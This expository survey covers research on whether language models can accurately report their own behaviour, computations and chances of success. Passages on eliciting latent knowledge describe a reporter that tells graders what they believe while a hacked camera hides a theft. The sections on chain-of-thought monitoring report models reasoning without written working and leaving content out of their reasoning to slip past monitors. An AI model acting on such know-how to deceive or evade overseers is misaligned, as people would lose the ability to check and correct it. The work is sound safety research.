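Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at describing its own habits. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. In another, it earned a reward for leaving them out. Neither the examples nor the reward mentioned a rule. The table gives averages for 100 new dishes:

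| | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five it names as ones it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The score of 0.48 can't have been a report of the rule, because the model had no such rule before training. The middle row suggests the problem was that the training discouraged the words themselves, so the model also stopped writing "butter" when it described other people's cooking. Saying that it avoids butter would require the model to use a word it has learned not to write.

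That can't be the whole explanation, since the models in the word game had also learned to avoid a word and could still often identify it. Those models were larger, and they had a use for the word because the game required them to steer somebody else towards it. Agarwal also added 20 examples of correct self-description to the imitation training, but this didn't restore the model's ability to name the ingredients.

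When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model was right 87.8 per cent of the time about whether it would include each of the five. Guessing only from how often it used each ingredient would have been right 77.4 per cent of the time, and the best probe of its activations was right 83.8 per cent of the time. But an ingredient list is most of a recipe, so the model was nearly performing the task again, whereas naming what it avoids requires describing a pattern across many recipes.

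### Carrying the one

Describing how a model's network arrives at an answer is much harder than describing what the model tends to do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59.

They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations with components called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Two calculations run side by side:

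- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that particular pair. This works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The later layers combine the two. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

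When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. This is the method taught in schools, but nothing in the traced calculation carries a 1. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features, so asking for a one-word answer in ordinary English hadn't prompted a different method.

The researchers checked in another context that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature is also active when the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can do by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

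Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false account to the model learning to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying ones. It learned to do sums through repeated small adjustments that made correct answers more likely, and no text showed it the resulting method. Its explanation would therefore be the same whichever method its network used. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them using a method, similar to turning the hand of a clock, that very few textbooks describe.

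The evidence for the false account is one short exchange, and the tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because a person who just sees that the answer is 95 might respond by showing how to work it out.

The German second-graders in Siegler and Stern's study also claimed to have done arithmetic they had skipped, but most of them were describing the shortcut within a few sums. A language model's network doesn't change as it does more sums, so there is no reason to expect its explanation to improve. Piaget thought that awareness starts from an action's goal and result and works inwards. The models that call themselves risk-seeking and the model that says it carried the one fit the first part of this view, but nobody has seen a model work inwards unaided.

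### Could an outsider have given the same report?

Introspection is a report about one's own states that depends on those states and not only on general knowledge or outside evidence. Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this definition. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient test that requires the report to be accurate and the state to have helped cause it.

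Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so they judged that it was imitating human writers. They also asked an older Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When the temperature was low, the model correctly reported this, citing the consistency of its recent responses. They count this kind of report as minimal introspection, because the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the answer.

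In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a patient who reads her own temperature off a thermometer isn't introspecting. They say introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, four newer models nearly always said that their sampling temperature was high, and when asked for a factual one, they said it was low, whatever the real setting. The models also couldn't judge their own temperature better than other models could.

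The stricter test is more useful here, because if an outsider could give the same description from the same text, there is no need to ask the agent. An agent that can give a description an outsider could not is often said to have privileged access.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models can predict their own responses. The researchers asked a model about a response it had not given, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals. Models not trained on this task did about as well as guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama.

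On new kinds of prompt, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, and more examples didn't close the gap. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time.

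Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without training it further on questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

They suggest that the model runs through the beginning of its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models couldn't predict things like the length of a response or the name of a story's main character, since a network can't run through a whole story before writing its first word. It would also make the ability closer to acting than to describing, because an agent can rehearse its next turn without knowing anything general about how it navigates.

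A similar shortcut could explain a result in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with particular words. The model then often correctly answered the new question "What will my first word likely be?" But the researchers limited its output to the 50 words used in training, so a model that began its usual answer regardless of the question would also have been right.

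Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that when models are as different as Llama and GPT-4o, one may be bad at predicting the other only because the two work differently. They therefore compared models with nearly identical ones, including copies that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. For each of 21 models, they measured which of two sentences it gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, but it suggests that the ability to use language doesn't automatically bring privileged access of this kind.

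Larger patterns of behaviour seem even harder for models to describe. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as drop a correct answer when a user objected, then compared these predictions with the models' actual behaviour. Even when a model was shown the exact test questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour averaged only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When the same questions were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the model's behaviour better, at 0.35. The models could predict something about how AI systems behave, but showed little sign of being able to identify which tendencies were their own.

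### A word planted in the network

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model about a state that no outsider could guess from the prompt. He recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "constellations" and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

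He counted a response as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the word, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice anything. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable.

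In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations beforehand, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to asking an agent why it did something. The model's answer depended on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, but this also means that anyone who can alter those activations can make the model claim it intended a word it did not produce.

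Naming the injected word is less impressive than detecting it, because the injection makes the model more likely to write that word anyway. The argument therefore depends mostly on what the model has detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an anomaly but can't identify it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could distinguish a concept injected into their activations from anything else unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials, even after instructions explaining the difference. Opus 4.1 might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models. They also note that a simple rule could detect injections by printing a warning whenever the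 activations grow too large, without representing anything about the network's own states.

If these critics are right, an agent might report that something is unusual about its processing, as a driver might notice a strange noise from the engine. Such a report would be useful, but much less specific than a description of the two routes to 95.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

Researchers who can trace a model's calculation can teach the model to describe it correctly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing analysis methods to find what a model's features respond to, how its activations affect one another, and which words of a prompt influence its answer. They then fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of these explanations. The models could explain some new cases, and a model generally learned to explain its own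 computations better than even a much more capable model learned to explain them.

A model might still learn to imitate the explanations without using its own states. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence against this. They fine-tuned models to say which features of an input had influenced their answers. The researchers could check these explanations by changing the input. The training explanations came from an earlier version of the model, or from a different model that behaved similarly. After training, the model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model that had supplied the training explanations. When other training changed the model's behaviour, its explanations changed too, even though the training explanations stayed the same. This worked only while the training explanations remained fairly close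 to the model's current behaviour.

The gains seem limited to what the training covered. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron (a small unit of the network). A model can often guess such a value from the text, so the researchers altered the signals during training to make guessing unreliable. The models could then report the signals at new positions in a text, but not for neurons or layers left out of training.

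Other studies found similar limits. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses, but the models showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour but not other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they did before training.

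A model could therefore probably learn to describe its two routes for adding 36 and 59, and to give the same account of 47 + 28. Nothing so far suggests that it could then explain how it chooses a path through a building. People also have to trace the calculations before they can write the examples, so the model learns to repeat discoveries about itself that people have already made in similar cases.

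### Robot controllers that stop answering

Language models act by producing text, but a robot arm needs numbers that specify how far to move and turn. Engineers often build the arm's controller by fine-tuning a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, on recordings of people operating robots.

A vision-language model can lose its ability to answer questions when it is trained to control a robot. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B on robot movements alone cut its score from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Mixing in an equal amount of question-and-answer data didn't prevent the decline.

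The researchers conclude that the training overwrote what the model needed to understand pictures. But the test's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing without seeing the pictures would get about half of them right. The controller's near-zero score suggests that it had stopped giving answers in a usable form. It might still have recognised the objects, and probing its activations could have shown whether it did.

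The link between words and movements can also fail in the other direction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that a recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction, such as "pick up the cup". A controller can often predict the next movement from the images alone, so it learns to ignore the instruction.

Some controllers keep their language. *Actions as Language* (2025) represents the robot's movements as ordinary text, which the original model could learn with much smaller changes to its network. The trained model kept its ability to answer questions about pictures, and in over 800 trials with real robots it could follow instructions in several languages and handle some tasks it had not trained on. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes restoring lost language without further training, by merging the numbers in the controller's network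 with those in the original model's.

These repairs preserve or restore the verbal abilities the model had before it learned to move. A controller that can still answer "Is there a cup on the table?" may be no better able to describe how it grips one. To find out, a researcher could train it to handle cups in an unusual way, such as always by the rim, without mentioning this in words, and then ask how it picks them up. This would be similar to the test with risky choices, but harder, because the habit would consist of movements rather than words.

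### Redescription in children and in models

In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, children recode a skill in more usable forms after they have mastered it. The models that learned to take risks could describe the habit without this second stage, probably because they already had the concept and the words when training began. Where no ready-made concept fits, as with the two routes for adding, the model's stated method comes from other people's descriptions, and only training with correct explanations has been shown to help. One close parallel is that describing a skill can interfere with performing it. Some five- and six-year-olds changed how they crawled to match what they had said, and models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour began to behave differently. But a child with a wrong theory about balancing blocks can still balance them with her eyes closed, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite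 a model's earlier ability. Most of these studies tested descriptions only after training had finished, so they would have missed a delay. If models redescribe their skills, some copies of a network saved partway through training should perform the skill as well as the final network but describe it much worse.

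## Whether reports and written models can check what an agent knows and can do

An agent that runs errands in an office building tells its supervisor that the door to the loading bay is unlocked. She tries the door and finds it locked. What she should do about the agent depends on why it was wrong, and there are three main possibilities:

- The agent has nothing to report. It has never been to the loading bay, or it went there and kept no information about the door.
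- The agent has the information but can't turn it into an answer. It always goes round by the street, as if it had registered that the door is locked, but this affects its moves and not its words.
- The agent could give the right answer, but its training has made it give another. Perhaps people rewarded answers that matched the official floor plan, and the plan is out of date.

An agent with nothing to report needs to explore more. If it has knowledge but can't express it, clearer questions or solved examples may help. Neither remedy works on an agent that has learned to match its reports to the floor plan, and a more capable agent would only be better at predicting what the plan shows.

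The experiments described so far mostly concern missing information or access. AI safety researchers have written more about agents whose training rewards the wrong answer.

### A diamond and a camera

The best-known account of the problem is Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their imaginary example, an AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor within the system takes a camera view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted views, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to views people would like. Many series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the view.

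Some of those series might end with a thief taking the diamond while a hacked camera still shows it in place. The predictor might still contain information about the theft, since it had to predict the actions' effects. People could therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where they could tell the right answer themselves.

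This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. The Alignment Research Center compares their answers in *ELK prize results*:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
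|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond goes and the camera is hacked | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people can judge every training case correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters begin to disagree only on cases where people can't tell which one is right. The rule follower and the map user in the four-room flat also looked identical until somebody locked a door, but then an observer could see which of them was stuck.

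Mistakes in the grading favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong because the view misleads them. The direct translator gives the true answer every time and scores 99.5 per cent, while the human simulator makes the same 50 mistakes and scores 100 per cent.

One proposed fix rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator's answer changes with what has happened to the diamond, even when the camera view and therefore the human simulator's answer stay the same. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the view, then describes it. Its answers would vary a great deal without being any more informative.

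People could also stage thefts and train the reporter to answer "no". For example, they could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. This would remove the simplest human simulator, but the reporter might then learn to say what a person who knew about photographs would believe. It would then fail on tricks that nobody had staged.

The example also assumes that the predictor has information about where the diamond is. If the hacked camera plays a recording forever, the predictor can get every future view right without that information. An answer of "yes" would still be wrong, but the predictor might have no information about the diamond's location to report.

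### What correct grading leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the environment. If the errand agent's model gives a 70 per cent chance that the loading bay is unlocked, "unlocked" is an honest answer even though the door is locked.

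Any agent can be honest, but it needs enough information to be truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to work out the answer. This suggests that rewarding true answers will make capable agents honest.

Their other results show two ways the plan can fail. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its training objective however conditions change. If the graders make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will give the answers the graders believe, as in the example with 10,000 cases. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the graders.

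Their example is an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Every label in training is right. Later the agent receives code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Labelling code correctly and predicting the engineer's label would have earned the same reward throughout training, but on this code they give different answers.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training can't guarantee honesty if it doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well, but this doesn't make honesty unlikely. Real training procedures favour some networks over others, perhaps including simpler ones, and whether they favour the honest one is an open question. A direct translator might be simpler because it doesn't need to model a person, or more complicated because it has to translate from an unfamiliar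 internal code.

The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine activations as well as answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but a probe also has to learn from labelled examples, and the same graders supply the labels. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "the diamond", it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

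*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under evaluators of differing quality and telling it how good each one is. In use, the model is asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that it will learn how answers should change as evaluators improve, and continue that trend past the best evaluator in training. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the data fit more than one way of continuing the trend.

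### Two hundred errands

An agent's descriptions can still be useful when they are wrong. If wrong descriptions reliably come before failures, a supervisor may be able to treat them as a warning without knowing why they are wrong.

Suppose the agent draws a map of each building before running an errand there. Over 200 errands, it draws an accurate map 90 times and succeeds 120 times:

| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
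|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Inaccurate map | 48 | 62 | 110 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time with an accurate map and 44 per cent of the time without one. For a table like this, the correlation is

(72 × 62 − 18 × 48) / √(90 × 110 × 120 × 80) = 3,600 / 9,749 ≈ 0.37.

That is a little lower than the correlations Zhang and colleagues found between models' written maps and their answers.

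If the supervisor cancelled every errand with an inaccurate map, she would avoid 62 of the 80 failures but lose 48 of the 120 successes, or 40 per cent. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a failure does relative to the benefit of a success. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −2, running every errand gives 120 − 160 = −40, and running only those with accurate maps gives 72 − 36 = 36. If a failure scores only −0.5, the totals are 80 and 63.

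The correlation also doesn't show that the agent uses its maps. Suppose half the errands were in small buildings and half in large ones:

| | Accurate map: successes | Inaccurate map: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Small buildings | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Large buildings | – | 40 of 100 |

These figures add up to the same totals, but the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in small buildings whether or not its map is right, and it never draws an accurate map in large ones. The supervisor then learns nothing from the maps that she couldn't have learned from the size of the building, and teaching the agent to draw better maps would not help it run errands.

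### Asking the agent whether it will succeed

The supervisor could skip the map and ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. If such a model was 80 per cent confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 were right. Success at an agent's task is harder to forecast because it depends on a long series of actions and their results.

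An agent that always forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success but succeeds half the time is overconfident. Even an agent whose average forecast is right may be unable to tell which tasks it will fail. Researchers call this ability discrimination and measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. The maps in the invented example would score 0.69 if treated as forecasts.

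In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult tasks that required changes to existing software. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished change. This copy could read files but not run code. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

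| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished work didn't help. With only 100 tasks, the small differences in discrimination could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the model more confident, while a model that sees only the task has to work out what might go wrong. In one case, a model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before the work because the change needed an exact name that it had no way to look up. After seeing neat code for the change, a copy of the model estimated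 82 per cent, but the code failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered them equally for successes and failures. The researchers found that a simple statistical correction to its ordinary forecasts made them almost perfectly calibrated. This doesn't help a supervisor choose between tasks, because a forecaster that can hardly tell successes from failures becomes well calibrated by forecasting about 35 per cent for nearly every task.

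These forecasts are also not quite self-reports, since one copy of the model judged another copy's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models about their own attempts and found the same overconfidence, although most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail.

In one of their experiments, a model was offered nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. It earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Taking every contract or none would earn nothing on average, while perfectly forecasting which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

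Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious as it saw its results. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It could already tell to some extent which tasks it was likely to fail, and it began accepting fewer of them, though it didn't get better at identifying them. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and earned roughly nothing.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. The forecasts were wrong, but they were still good evidence of which contracts a model would accept. A report can therefore help predict what an agent will try even when it is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

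In another experiment, the models gave a forecast after every step of a longer software task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that could reason in writing did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may differ.

### Training an agent to forecast

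Researchers can usually check a forecast of success against what later happened, unlike an answer about the diamond, so they can train forecasts on outcomes instead of on what a person believed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in text-based games and a simulated shop.

At each step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, that it would eventually succeed. If *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of its reward was

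1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Under this formula, the agent gets the highest average reward by forecasting its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79, while a forecast of 0.9 gives 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43.

In the household game ALFWorld, this training cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent worse at the game. When Hathidara trained the model on recorded games instead, its discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment.

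Part of that rise occurs because long attempts usually fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained forecasts still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, while the untrained ones were near chance.

Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent had learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one. The small and large buildings illustrate the same limitation. Such forecasts can help a supervisor decide which tasks to give the agent, but they are less useful for deciding when to interrupt it during a task.

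The method also depends on measuring success correctly. If a person glances at a screen to decide whether the agent succeeded, the training rewards forecasts of what she will conclude from the screen. An agent that guards a diamond could then learn to make well-calibrated forecasts of whether she will be satisfied, rather than of whether the diamond is safe.

### Descriptions that an agent acts on

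The rule follower in the flat had a correct floor plan but didn't use it to choose its moves. Engineers can prevent this by building an agent that has to act from its description of the environment. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a game's rules and some records of play, then writes a Python program that simulates the game. An ordinary search program chooses moves by trying them in the simulation.

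*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions in such a program. One gives the legal moves in a position, another gives the position that results from a move, and others give whose turn it is, what each player can see, and the final scores. In games with hidden cards, another function generates complete histories that fit what a player has seen, so that the search can account for what the other players might hold.

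The map user's list of doors was a small description of this kind. A supervisor could read such a list before the agent set off, and if it included a door that doesn't exist, she would know that the agent might try to walk through a wall.

She could also delete a door from the list and see whether the agent's route changed. The map user would go another way. The rule follower would give different answers after the same change to its floor plan, but it would still take its old route. Editing a description therefore tests whether it influences behaviour, which a correlation between the two can't show.

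A supervisor can learn more from an edit than from a single comparison if she predicts the result. Any change to a language model's prompt might disturb its behaviour a little, but if she deletes one door from the map and the agent reroutes exactly the journeys that used it, she has much better evidence that the agent relies on the map. The same test works on a language model agent that keeps notes. She could change a door's status from "locked" to "open" in the notes but leave the record of the agent's travels alone. If the agent still avoided the door, it would be relying on the record.

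*PoE-World* (2025) points out that WorldCoder, an earlier system, struggled beyond simple grid worlds because it had to search for a single large program that explained the whole environment. PoE-World instead writes many small programs, each covering one aspect of how the environment behaves, and multiplies their probabilities. If one program gives a door an 80 per cent chance of opening and another gives 60 per cent, the simplest version multiplies these to get 0.48 for opening and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for staying shut. It then divides 0.48 by the total, 0.56, to get an 86 per cent chance of opening. From a brief demonstration, the system wrote models good enough to plan with in Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

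A written model that drives behaviour can still be wrong, and the usual tests may miss the error. When the model is a program, researchers often check it by making random moves in the game and comparing its predictions with what happens. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a program can pass this test and still be too inaccurate for an agent to play well using it.

Rare rules are one way this can happen. If a rule matters in one position in 1,000, a test of 500 random positions has a 61 per cent chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). But good play is not random and may reach such positions often. The search may even make them more frequent, because if the program omits a rule that penalizes a move, that move looks better in the simulation than it is, and the search will tend to choose it. A better test would use positions that the agent reaches when it plays to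 win.

The program shows what this kind of agent will act on, but not necessarily everything it knows. The language model that wrote the program might have left out information it has about the game, or might describe the rules differently in conversation. For a supervisor who wants to know what the agent will do, the program is usually more useful than a full account of its knowledge, at least in environments simple enough to describe in code that she has time to read.

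### Reasoning in writing

Most language model agents have no separate world model, but many write out their reasoning before they act. People, or other language models acting as monitors, can read this chain of thought and stop an action that looks dangerous. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

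Written reasoning is a report, but it can also be part of the calculation. An ordinary network passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to solve a long problem in a single pass. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and continue. The text then serves partly the same function as the program in a game-playing agent, and editing it should change the result. When Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the opening of its reasoning from another position, its next move mostly followed that inserted text.

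If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, its written reasoning doesn't have to contain the steps that led to the answer, though it may. Written reasoning is therefore less useful as a check the more a model can do without it.

Recent evidence suggests that models can do more without written working than they used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes one of the tests. Without written working, earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that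 would take about 40 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often they leave things out unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. The better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning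 to become harder as models improve.

If so, the trend will be hard to avoid, because predicting text well is also much of what makes a model useful. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and argues that all the leading companies should report on it in their own models.

Training may be able to make a model's reasoning more informative about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards this. Suppose a model will either delete a file or keep it, and a reader thinks both are equally likely. Reasoning that shows which action the model will take provides one bit of information, while reasoning that fits either action equally well provides none. The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy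 a particular monitor.

The training helped with three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because earlier training had rewarded hiding things from a monitor. In other models, it made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. These results are encouraging, but reasoning can reveal what a model will do without revealing why. For example, a model that wrote only "I will delete the file" and then deleted it would score well, even though a monitor would not know its reason.

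### Matching the check to the error

The supervisor with the locked loading bay could narrow down what went wrong by sending the agent on errands from several starting points, as in the test with the closed street. If it keeps trying the door, it probably either lacks the information that the door is locked or doesn't use it to choose its moves. If it always goes round by the street, it may have that information, or it may only have a habit of taking that route.

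If the agent does seem to have the information, she could give it some solved examples from other buildings and time to reason, then ask again. A better answer would suggest that it had trouble expressing the information. If it still said "unlocked", she could change the official floor plan but not the door. If the answer changed to match the plan, that would show that the agent was repeating the plan.

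| Check | Error it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with a place the examiner knows | The report is wrong | The reason it is wrong |
| Block a route and watch the agent's journeys | The agent lacks the information, or has it and doesn't report it | Information that none of the journeys depend on |
| Give solved examples and time to reason, then ask again | The agent had trouble expressing the information | An answer that training has rewarded for matching people's beliefs |
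| Stage a misleading scene whose truth the examiner knows | The agent reports what a deceived person would believe | Deceptions that nobody can stage |
| Edit the written model or reasoning | The agent doesn't act on its description | Mistakes in a description that it does act on |
| Compare forecasts with results | The agent is overconfident or can't tell which tasks it will fail | Failures that look like successes |

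Several of these checks take little effort, but most need an examiner who knows the truth or can find it out. Editing the agent's description is an exception, because the examiner can see whether the agent's behaviour follows the description without knowing whether it is right. Editing doesn't help with a question like the one about the diamond if the agent's answer affects nothing else it does.
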